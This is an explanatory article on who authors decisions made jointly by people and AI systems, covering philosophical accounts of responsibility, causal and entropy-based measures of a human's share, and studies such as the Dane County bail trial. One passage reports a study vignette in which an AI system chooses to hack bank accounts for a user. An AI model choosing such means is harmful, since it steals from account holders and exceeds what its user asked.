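# Who made the decision? Tests of human and AI authorship in jointly made choices

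## What it means to author a decision

A joint decision is one to which a person and an AI system both contributed options, information, reasons or the final selection. Recruiters, doctors and public officials now make such decisions routinely. Authorship is the relation that makes a decision someone's own. The term is unnecessary when one person works out the options, weighs them and picks one, but it becomes useful when people and AI systems divide that work, because the person who signs the decision may have done very little of it.

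Suppose a town official must spend 10 million dollars on flood defences. She gives an AI system the river records, the maps and the budget, and it returns four plans. Plan A raises the river wall in the town centre. Plan B digs a basin upstream to hold back storm water. Plan C pays for flood doors and pumps in individual houses, and plan D rebuilds the drains in the low-lying eastern district. Each plan comes with a page of reasons. The system recommends B on the grounds that it protects the most homes for the money, and the official approves it.

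It isn't clear from this example who made the decision. Her name is on the approval and she could have picked A, but the system supplied all the options and everything that sets B apart from the others. We also don't know whether she read the reasons, whether she would ever have thought of a basin, whether she had an afternoon or four minutes to decide, or whether the number of homes is what she cares about most. The tests of authorship differ on which of these missing facts matter.

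The question is who chose plan B, not who digs the basin. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina separates responsibility for a decision from responsibility for an action, since a person can decide to do something and never get to do it. Somebody still chose plan B even if the council runs out of money and cancels the basin.

### Four things that authorship is not

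Causal contribution is the easiest to confuse with authorship, but it is too widespread to identify who made a decision. The official's signature, the AI system, the engineers who trained it and the clerk who measured the river in 1987 all helped to bring about the basin. Even a decisive cause may not amount to authorship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and, without deciding to, sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect.

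Accountability concerns who must answer for the outcome. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) distinguishes between who is to blame for a decision, who made it and who can justify it. Often the same person is all three. But a manager may take the blame for a choice her employee made, an example Zeiser borrows from the accountability scholar Mark Bovens. And someone who relies on an opaque system may deserve blame for carelessness even though she cannot justify what she approved.

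Legal liability is a duty under the law to pay or to accept a penalty. A person or an organisation can be liable without having decided anything, as when an employer owes damages for an employee's negligence. A farmer whose field the basin floods might have a claim against the town whether the official, the system or a coin toss selected plan B.

The feeling that a decision is one's own is a poor guide to whether it is. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch over a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, the software greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility. Those with one available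 action felt less responsible than the others, whose ratings did not differ measurably whether they had two, four or six. If two options preserve the feeling as well as six do, the feeling is a poor measure of how much of the deciding a person did. An interface designer could keep the official feeling in charge by listing plan B beside an absurd plan E. Faas and colleagues warn about pseudo-choices of this kind.

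Onlookers do somewhat better, though they need to know the facts. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that turned out badly. Readers rated how far the decision belonged to the human reviewer on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.66 when the AI had only searched and organised documents, 4.70 when it had drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and 3.88 when it had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had checked for obvious procedural errors. Liu and Li acknowledge that the ratings partly measure reading comprehension, because the accounts told readers how much judgment the reviewer had exercised. The ratings still suggest that people treat ownership of a decision as a matter of degree.

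### Watson's two faces of responsibility

Gary Watson's essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) provides the philosophical basis for separating authorship from accountability. Watson was answering Susan Wolf, who had criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever flows from their own values. Wolf thought these theories capture only a shallow kind of responsibility because they leave out how a person came by those values. In her best-known example, a sadistic dictator raises his son JoJo to be the same sort of tyrant, and JoJo is happy to be one. Wolf argued that it may be unfair to hold JoJo responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that torture is wrong.

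Watson replied by distinguishing two ideas. Conduct is *attributable* to a person when it comes from her values and so shows what she stands for. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, describes it as "expressive of who she is and where she stands on questions of value". *Accountability* concerns what other people may demand of her and how they may blame or punish her if she falls short. Sanctions raise a problem of fairness that attribution does not, and Watson held that nobody should suffer them without a reasonable opportunity to avoid them. On this view, JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him even if it would be unfair to blame him for it.

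Suppose the town official studies all four plans and picks B because she puts homes ahead of the shops in the centre. A contractor has forged the soil survey, and the basin wall collapses. The choice of B was hers and expressed her priorities, but it would be unfair to blame her for the collapse if no reasonable check would have exposed the forgery. Or suppose her deputy picks B while she is on leave. If the town's rules make her answerable to the council for whatever her office does, she is accountable for a decision she did not make.

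Authorship is attributability applied to choices. Zeiser makes this connection explicitly and argues that AI support can create a gap in attributability even when someone is to blame.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the split and argues that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability. On this view, a person is responsible for something when it reflects her judgments about what counts in favour of what, so that it makes sense to ask her to justify it. The disagreement matters less for joint decisions than it might seem, because on Smith's view, too, one has to find out whether the approval of B reflects any judgment the official made about B. Smith also allows that a person can be open in principle to a demand for justification even when nobody is in a position to make it, so whose judgment it was and who may call her to account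 remain separate questions. In a chapter of *Oxford Studies in Agency and Responsibility Volume 5*, Watson comes closer to Smith than he did in his early essay. He finds a first-personal form of answerability within attributability and treats the second-personal form as a kind of accountability.

Smith's condition complicates the verdict on the official if she signs without reading. She has still judged that the system is reliable or that the file is not worth an afternoon, and she can fairly answer for that judgment. But the judgment is about the system, and it would have led her to approve A or D just as readily. Deferring means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, rather than because of the reasons for it. A person can therefore be the full author of a decision to defer without being the author of the decision she defers to.

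### What depends on the answer

One familiar reason authorship matters is that it affects who deserves credit or blame. If the basin saves the town, the official may be promoted for judgment she never exercised, and the town may rely on that judgment the next time, when there is no system to help her. If the basin fails, she may be punished for a choice in which she had no real part, while whoever configured the system faces no consequences.

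A public body's decision may also have no legal force if the wrong person made it, because legislatures assign particular decisions to particular office-holders. The federal judge McMahon (2026) considered such a case in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Endowment is a US agency that funds scholarship, and its statute gives authority over grants to a chairperson, who acts with the advice of a council. In April 2025, more than 1,400 grants, together worth over $100 million, were terminated. The termination letters carried the name of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald.

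McMahon found that McDonald had not made the decision. Two staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had chosen the grants. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short project descriptions and asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. He then put the replies into the lists that went to McDonald, who did not know where the replies came from. McDonald asked the two to spare some of the grants, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". They refused. DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them. McMahon held that DOGE had exercised the decisive authority without any statutory basis, one of three grounds on which she ruled against the government.

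The ruling establishes that a judge may ask who made a decision rather than rely on the signature. It doesn't support the idea that an AI system can decide in an official's place, because the people who displaced McDonald were human. The opinion treats liability as a separate question. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. In a passage that SDNY Blog reprints, McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that its use excused nothing.

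Authorship also matters politically. The flood official holds her post so that someone the town can question and replace will weigh homes against shops, and the east side against the centre. If a system that no one in the town had instructed did that weighing, voters could remove her and get the same weighing from her successor. They would still choose who signs the decision, but they would have less say over what is done in their name.

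### Five criteria and three ways to use them

Five criteria recur in attempts to say whether the person made a joint decision:

- Counterfactual dependence: the outcome would have been different if the person's input had been different.
- Unaided ability: the person could have produced acceptable options without the AI.
- Understanding of the rationale: the person grasps the considerations that count for the chosen option over its rivals, whether or not she can follow the computation that produced the recommendation.
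- Effective veto: the person had the authority to reject what the AI proposed, and also the time, information and competence to use that authority when it was needed.
- Tracking: the outcome responds to the relevant person's reasons and would change if those reasons changed.

Much confusion comes from not specifying whether a criterion for authorship is meant to be necessary, sufficient, or only evidence. Whoever fails a necessary criterion is not the author, and whoever passes a sufficient one is. If the criterion is only evidence, passing or failing it makes authorship more or less likely.

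A signature is not sufficient for authoring a decision, because McDonald's name was on letters about a choice he did not make. It is not necessary either, because a fire chief can order an evacuation by shouting. One counterexample is enough to rule out sufficiency or necessity, but a signature is still evidence of authorship, because most people who sign a decision did make it.

Passing a test is strong evidence of authorship only if authors pass it much more often than non-authors do. A test that nearly every author passes is almost worthless if nearly everyone else passes it too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of officials who made their decisions pass a test, and 60 per cent of those who rubber-stamped them also pass. A pass then multiplies the odds of authorship by 90/60, or 1.5, so an auditor who began at even odds should raise the probability of authorship only to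 60 per cent.

A decision can also have two authors. The official might set the priorities and the system find the plan that best serves them, much as two people write a budget together. Whether an AI system can be an author at all is disputed, and Faas and colleagues note that the dominant philosophical accounts reserve moral agency for humans. Someone who believes only humans can be authors can still apply the five criteria, because they concern the person's share. The rest may belong to the developers, the employer or no one.

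*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) argues that nobody authored the decision in a hiring case. A firm trains a system on its own past records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter goes through the ranked shortlist and can override it at any point, so she has control. Yet she never considers what merit ought to mean, and Walton argues that no one else did so in a way that they could answer for. This conclusion may be too quick, because somebody at the firm picked the label and the records. It holds only if that person gave no thought to what they would reward.

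The town could be in a similar position. Its system ranked the plans by homes protected per dollar. The official may never have asked whether a hospital should count for more than a house, and the programmers may have left that measure as a default, with no particular town in mind. In that case no one authored the choice of measure, even if the official was the sole author of the choice of B by that measure.

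## Whether the outcome depended on the human's input

An obvious test of whether the flood official made the decision is whether the town's plan would have been different if she had responded differently. Someone whose response could not have changed the plan seems more like a witness to the decision than its author.

The standard definition of this kind of dependence comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Causation* (1973), which builds on David Hume's remark that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis judged whether such claims are true by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. So to find what would have happened if the official had picked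 plan A, one keeps the budget, the software and the contractors as they were, changes her reply and traces the consequences.

For Lewis, one event depends causally on another when the first would have happened if the second had, and would not have happened if the second had not. He also applied the idea to ranges of alternatives. A barometer's reading depends on the air pressure because each pressure would have produced a different reading. The choice of flood plan depends on the official in the same way if each reply she might have given would have produced a different plan.

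### Starting the work and choosing the plan

An official can control whether the town builds anything without controlling what it builds. Suppose the system settles on plan B by itself and shows her a single button marked "go". If she presses it, the town digs the basin, and if she doesn't, the town does nothing. Whether the basin is dug depends on her, but she cannot get the town a higher river wall instead. At most she is the author of the decision to go ahead. It seems she could be the author of the choice of B over A, C and D only if she had a menu on which picking A would get the town plan A.

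*Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, describes a forest that would have burned in May if heavy rain in April had not soaked it, and that burned in June instead. On their account, the rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but it did not cause the forest to burn. Likewise, pressing "go" causes the town to build the basin rather than nothing, but it does not cause the town to build the basin rather than the wall. A claim that an outcome depended on someone therefore needs to name the alternative outcome.

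In the humanities grants case, McDonald could not change the selection even by asking DOGE to.

People also seem to see whoever chose the means as the greater cause of an outcome. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts for a user. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the hacking, participants rated the AI as the greater cause, at 79.5 out of 100 against 50.9 for the user. When the user had also specified the hacking, they rated the user higher, at 82 against 62.2 for the AI. Yet in that second version participants thought the losses depended about equally on both, since their estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ measurably.

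So people don't assign causal credit based on dependence alone. But the ratings concern the causes of a crime rather than authorship, and they may partly reflect a preference for blaming humans. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the human's and AI's roles, participants consistently rated the human as the greater cause, even where the human and the AI did the same thing.

### An outcome that was coming anyway

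A famous argument about moral responsibility suggests that she could be the author of the outcome even if it didn't depend on which plan she picked. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and if Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will intervene with a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt held that he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what happened.

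The flood office could work in a similar way. Suppose someone has set the system to enact plan B even if the official picks another plan or hasn't replied by five o'clock. She doesn't know this. She studies the four plans and picks B because it protects the most homes. At three o'clock her approval sends the order to the contractor and switches off the fallback. The town would have got the basin whatever she did, yet the choice of B looks as much hers as it would in an office with no fallback.

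A simple default would not have this effect. If the system enacts B only when she stays silent, she can still get the town a wall by picking A. The phrase "if she had not approved B" is ambiguous here because she could have stayed silent, which leads to the basin, or picked A, which leads to the wall. Anyone applying the test therefore has to consider each reply she could have given.

The best-known objection to Frankfurt's argument, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the flicker of freedom, is that Black needs some early sign of what Jones is about to decide, and it is up to Jones whether to give it. Frankfurt granted that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because of Black. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* goes further and calls Frankfurt's argument a bad one that should not persuade anyone who starts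 from the commonsense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

The flood case survives these objections because the fallback controls only what the town builds, whereas Black could have controlled what Jones decided. The official could have decided on plan A, though the system would then have overridden her decision. So even someone who insists that authors must be able to decide otherwise can accept that she authored the choice of B. The case rules out only the stronger requirement that a different decision would have changed the outcome.

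Some formal work on AI adopts that stronger requirement. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) interprets "could have done otherwise" as having an action that would prevent the outcome whatever the other agents do. The official had no such action, so by this definition she bears no responsibility for the basin, however carefully she chose it. The definition is useful for identifying people who could have stopped an outcome, but someone can choose an outcome without being able to stop it.

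### Pre-emption and overdetermination

On Lewis's account, the official can cause something that would have happened anyway. This is pre-emption, in which one potential cause produces the effect and a backup goes unused. Lewis defined causation as a chain of dependences. The basin depended on the order that the contractor received at three o'clock, because the fallback was off by then, and that order depended on her approval. Her approval therefore caused the basin, although the basin did not depend on it.

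This solution works only when something disables the backup before the effect occurs, a pattern that Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, identifies as early pre-emption. In the standard example of late pre-emption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's fails to break the bottle only because it has already shattered. Two approvals sent to a contractor who acts on whichever arrives first would follow the same pattern. The chain of dependences breaks because, even when the first approval is about to arrive, the second is still on its way and could lead the contractor to act.

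Lewis returned to the problem in *Causation as Influence* (2000), where he proposed varying a cause slightly as well as removing it. The bottle would have shattered differently if Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at its neck, but the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

Another of his examples is closer to a joint decision. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They would have advanced even if one of the officers had kept quiet. But they obey the higher rank when orders conflict, so if the major had shouted "Retreat!" they would have retreated, while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. When an official and an AI system both select plan B, the official might be in the position of the major or the sergeant. A record of their agreement doesn't show which, so one has to find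 out what would happen if they disagreed.

Lewis concluded from Frankfurt's example that pre-emptive causation without dependence is enough to make an action someone's own. This is too broad as a general rule for authorship. If the official's elbow had hit the key for plan B at three o'clock, that would also have pre-empted the fallback, but the official would not have chosen plan B.

In other cases, called symmetrical overdetermination, neither cause pre-empts the other. Suppose the town's rules release the money if either the official or the system approves a plan, and both approve B at the same instant. Each approval was enough by itself, so the basin depended on neither. Lewis declined to test theories of causation on such cases because he had no firm opinion about them. Authorship seems easier to judge, because if the official chose B on its merits, the choice is still hers even though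 the system also approved it.

### The coin toss and the typing error

The outcome can also depend on which plan the official picks without her being the author of that choice. Suppose she has a free choice, with no fallback, and settles it by tossing a coin twice. Two heads would mean plan A, and heads then tails means plan B. She gets heads then tails and enters B, so the town digs the basin. The town's plan depends entirely on what she enters, but she did not prefer the basin to the wall for any reason. She is the author of a decision to leave the matter to chance, much as an official who signs without reading is the author of a decision to defer.

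Or suppose she studies the plans and chooses plan C, with its flood doors and pumps, but types 2 instead of 3 on a form that lists the plans by number. The outcome again depends on her keystroke, and this time the town gets a plan she had decided against.

Lewis held that a person controls an outcome when it depends on what she does and what she does depends on which outcome she wants. The coin-tosser meets only the first condition, since the coin would have fallen the same way even if she had wanted new drains. In the typing error, what the person wanted did not determine what she typed on that occasion.

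Adding Lewis's second condition excludes both cases, but it admits an official who wants B only because the system ranked it first. If the system had ranked D first, she would have wanted D and picked it. Excluding her as well means requiring the choice to depend on her reasons and not merely on her wishes, as the tracking criterion does.

### Checking dependence under altered circumstances

Halpern and Pearl's theory deals with fallbacks and double approvals. They describe a situation using variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. Let H be 1 if the official approves plan B and 0 if she does not, let M be the same for the AI system, and let B be 1 if the town builds the basin and 0 if it does not. Then B = max(H, M) if either approval is enough, and B = min(H, M) if the town requires both. Halpern and Pearl use equations of this form for two arsonists who drop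 matches in a forest. In one version either match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other it takes both.

They count an event as an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome depends on the event under some setting of the other variables, and that setting does not disturb the process by which the event produced the outcome.
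3. The event includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match is a cause of the fire, but dropping a match and sneezing is not.

The second condition solves the problem that arises when both the official and the system approve and either approval is enough. In that case, the town builds the basin whether H is 1 or 0. But if M is set to 0, as if the system had withheld its approval, the town builds the basin only if H is 1. So the official's approval was a cause, and by the same reasoning the system's was too.

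The Frankfurt-style case needs two more variables. Let S be 1 if someone has armed the fallback, and let F be 1 if the fallback fires, which happens only when S is 1 and H is 0. The town builds the basin if either H or F is 1. The official approved, so F stayed at 0. If we hold F at 0 and change H to 0, the town doesn't build the basin, so her approval is a cause.

Arming the fallback (S) was not a cause. The basin depends on S only if H is 0, and then only because the fallback fires (F = 1). The fallback never actually fired, so the second condition requires checking what happens when F is returned to 0. With H still at 0, the basin is then no longer the outcome even if the fallback is armed, so S fails the condition. The theory therefore distinguishes the official from the unused backup, which the simple test could not do.

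The verdict still depends on the model. If an analyst leaves out F and records only that the official approved and someone had armed the fallback, the two count equally as causes. Halpern and Pearl accept this and argue that the dispute should be about whether one model represents the events better than another. The definition has also changed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls its successive versions by far the most influential accounts of causation, but reports that dozens of papers have tried to improve on them.

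The answer also depends on which change one imagines. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) study systems that pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer. They call a bad outcome inevitable if people working without the AI would also have produced it, and avoidable if they would not. This comparison shows whether adding the AI made a difference, but not whether the human's review did. An official who would have chosen B by herself may still have approved it without reading anything.

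### Putting a number on it

Halpern and Pearl define causation as all or nothing. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern make it a matter of degree. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. If the event was not a cause, the degree is 0.

Voting is their main example. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have reversed the result by switching. No other changes are necessary, so k is 0 and each of them has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before one more switch would matter, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The same calculation applies to the official:

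| Whose act | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One of the majority in a 6 to 5 vote | 0 | 1 |
| One voter in an 11 to 0 vote | 5 | 1/6 |
| The official, when the town needs both her approval and the system's | 0 | 1 |
| The official, when either approval is enough and both approve | 1 | 1/2 |
| The official who tosses a coin, with no fallback | 0 | 1 |

These scores can add up to more than 1. The six majority voters' scores add up to 6, and the official and the system each score 1 when the town needs both approvals. A score of 1/2 means that the official's approval was one change away from being decisive, not that she made half the decision.

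In the Frankfurt-style case, the woman's score depends on which altered circumstances one allows. If one may imagine the fallback staying idle even though she has not approved, nothing else has to change and she scores 1. If the fallback is too reliable for that to be reasonable, one has to suppose instead that nobody armed it, which counts as one change and gives her a score of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same two scores for Suzy's throw, depending on whether one may suppose that the perfectly accurate Billy misses.

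Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, admits that the formula is naive. One alternative he mentions is 1/2^k, which would give each voter in the 11 to 0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6, though the official with a redundant approval would still score 1/2. Unequal voting weights are another problem. Halpern imagines two voters who support the same candidate, one with 8 votes and the other with 3. Suppose the 8 belong to an AI system and the 3 to the official, and a plan needs six of the eleven. If the system must cast its votes as a block, the official's votes never affect the outcome and she scores 0. If it can split them, she scores 1/2, because her votes decide the outcome when the system splits its own evenly. She would also score 1/2 if she had one vote and the system had a thousand.

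Halpern suggests correcting this by counting how many of the possible changes would make her decisive. The system could give plan B anything from 0 to 7 votes instead of 8, and her 3 votes decide the outcome if it gives 3, 4 or 5, so her score is 3/8. He cites some evidence that people judge responsibility by something like the original formula, and later evidence that they also consider how many ways someone's act could become decisive. Entropy-based measures address the related problem of how much a person's input changes the outcome across many decisions.

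Chockler and Halpern also define a person's degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility she should expect to have, given the situations she thought possible before she acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle, nobody knows which, holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Under the rule that either approval is enough, if the official thought the system was equally likely to approve B by itself or not, her degree of blame would be 3/4, halfway between 1/2 and 1. Her degree of blame may matter for accountability, but the calculation does not include how carefully she considered the four plans.

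### How far dependence goes

The official who tossed a coin scores 1, while the official who spent an afternoon on the plans and happened to agree with the system scores 1/2. These scores rank the two officials' authorship in the wrong order. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions by design, and they recommend the measure for jobs such as finding the parts of a computer system whose failure alone would change the result. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the approach to settings where chance affects the outcome, such as when agents must weigh a shorter journey against responsibility for a collision.

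The measure captures influence if we apply it to which plan the town gets and vary the system's behaviour in ways that could really have occurred. For example, the system might have recommended D, or made no recommendation, while the official still picked B. If the town would still have built B, she had real influence over the choice even when she and the system agreed.

A score of 0 weakens a claim of authorship more than a score of 1 strengthens it. Suppose the contractor had already started digging when the official's approval arrived, and nobody could have stopped him. She may have had excellent reasons for preferring the basin, but her approval did not affect the town's choice. A score of 1 would show that her entry determined which plan the town got, but she could have chosen that entry by flipping a coin.

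## Measuring how much the human changed the outcome

The 1/(k + 1) score applies to one decision at a time, and calculating it requires knowing what would have happened in other circumstances. But people who review AI recommendations for a living make hundreds of similar decisions, and the record of those decisions is also evidence. Suppose the town also pays for flood doors on private houses. The official decides several hundred applications a year, and an AI system recommends yes or no on each one. An auditor can compare her decisions with the system's recommendations to try to estimate how much of the outcome came from her.

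### Entropy and the human share

One way to do this uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit, an event with one chance in eight carries 3, and an event that was certain to happen carries none. Entropy is the average surprise over everything that might happen:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

If the official approves half of all applications, her next answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. If she approves 90 per cent, each yes carries only 0.15 bits of information and each no carries 3.32, so the entropy, which is the average, is 0.47 bits.

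Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use these quantities to define the human's share of causal responsibility. When the human has the final say, the formula is:

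Human share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

Here X is the human's choice and Y is the AI's output. The share is 0 if the AI's output is enough to predict the human's choice perfectly, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict the choice. Two later papers from the same group misprint the subtracted term as H(X).

Suppose the system recommends approving half the applications, and the official follows it 90 per cent of the time, whether it recommends approval or rejection. The recommendation and her decision are both yes in 45 per cent of cases, both no in 45 per cent, and differ in each direction in 5 per cent. H(X,Y) is therefore 1.47 bits, and subtracting H(Y), which is 1 bit, leaves 0.47. She also approves half the applications overall, so H(X) is 1 bit and her share is 0.47.

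| How often she follows the system | Her share |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.47 |
| 95% of the time | 0.29 |
| 99% of the time | 0.08 |
| Always | 0 |
| Half the time, because she tosses a coin | 1 |

She departed from the system's recommendation in only 10 per cent of the applications, but her share is 0.47 because rare departures count heavily when they can't be predicted from the recommendation. The share is therefore not the percentage of applications she settled. An official who departs in 11 per cent of cases has a share of 0.5. One who always does the opposite of what the system recommends has a share of 0, because her decisions are as predictable as those of an official who always follows it.

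The coin-tosser gets the top score, as she did in the 1/(k + 1) table, so a high share is not evidence that the person had reasons for her choices. The formula also gives no score to one of the clearest kinds of rubber-stamping. If the system recommends yes every time and the official approves everything, H(X) is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero.

The measure requires enough paired decisions to estimate the probabilities, all from a period in which neither the official's behavior nor the system's changed. Douer and Meyer, for example, advise caution where people are still learning.

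### The share a rational person would take

Douer and Meyer tried the measure on an imaginary weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human operator with some information of her own decides whether to fire. They calculated the share that a perfectly rational operator would take. Her share drops below 20 per cent if the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good.

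The calculation gives the same result whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it, because she has the same information and the same final say in both designs. But it leaves out time, and the designs might not be equivalent when an operator has only four seconds to stop a missile.

The operator's share is larger when she and the system's designers weigh errors differently. In one of the paper's cases, a weak operator working with a very good system has a share below 10 per cent when they weigh errors alike. Her share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent when they weigh errors very differently, because she then has good reason to discount the system's advice. A flood official's share would also be larger if she minded turning away a household in danger far more than the designers did.

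People don't necessarily take the share of a decision that a rational person would. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports early laboratory work in which 60 students played factory inspectors. Each student judged from a rectangle's height whether it was a defective item, which tended to be taller, or an intact one. A red or green square showed an automatic classifier's result. For half the students, defective and intact items overlapped heavily in height, which made these students weak inspectors. Everyone worked with both a weak classifier, which caught 69 per cent of defective items, and an accurate one, which caught 87 per cent. The students earned points for correct answers and lost them for mistakes, and afterwards rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

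| Student | Classifier | Rational share | Actual share | Student's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The weak students took nearly four times the share they should have when they worked with the accurate classifier. They were worse than the classifier at telling defective items from intact ones, so they would have done better to copy the coloured square every time. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their ability. A larger human share can therefore come partly from human errors.

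The students' ratings fall in the same order as their actual shares, which suggests that they had a fair sense of how much they were contributing. But a further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the classifier was than on their actual contributions. A red or green square is also much simpler than four flood plans with a page of reasons for each, so these results may not apply to a system that supplies such plans.

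### Someone who rightly agrees

The measure's results are least intuitive when the human is right to follow the AI. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. When an alert reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 tank sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty, and flushing that tank ruins the milk.

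The operator could climb up and look inside the tank before flushing it. Checking an empty tank costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full one costs about 5,040. But 99.975 per cent of the alerts are true, and even when the operator suspects a false alarm, the tank has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of being full. Flushing then costs him about 11 shekels on average, compared with almost 750 for checking. He should therefore flush every time, and if he does, his share is 0.

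Douer and colleagues then described an accident of this kind to five people at the factory. One of them, a control-room operator, thought the man who flushed the tank bore little responsibility. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, held him largely or fully responsible.

A score of 0 seems reasonable for the operator, because the alert determined which tanks he flushed. At most he was the author of a decision to trust the alerts. But someone who ignores the AI can also get a low score. Suppose the flood official never opens the system's recommendations. She reads every application, visits the houses, and reaches the same answer as the system 95 per cent of the time, because both are good at spotting houses that flood. If she and the system each approve half the applications, her share is 0.29, the same as that of a colleague who copies the system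 95 per cent of the time.

This happens because the formula measures how well the AI's output predicts the person's choice, and when two competent judges see the same evidence, each one's answer will predict the other's. If she and the system both always found the right answer, her share would be 0 even though she had worked alone.

ResQu attributes to the automation everything that can be predicted from the AI's output. A rival measure, from *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), scores humans and machines on the same terms. But it is meant for agents moving through a shared space, as in traffic, and would need considerable adaptation to work for a choice between flood plans.

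### Withholding the advice at random

To tell whether the AI influenced the human or the human merely agreed with it, researchers can withhold the AI's recommendation in a random selection of cases. Random selection makes the cases with and without the recommendation alike on average, so a systematic difference between the decisions must come from the advice.

Researchers did this with a judge's bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signed promise to return or must first deposit cash. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal history to estimate risks such as missing a court date, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The system is much simpler than a modern AI model, but the same question about influence applies. According to *Experimental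 Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation if the case number was even. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the study the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect those decisions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts for about 1,900 cases, from which one can work out these percentages:

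| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the advice was to release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the advice was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the formula in 70 per cent of cases without seeing its recommendation. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). An auditor who knew only that the judge agreed with the advice three-quarters of the time would badly overestimate its influence. The overall rate of cash bail could make the advice seem to have no influence, because the advice pushed some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the advice did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate.

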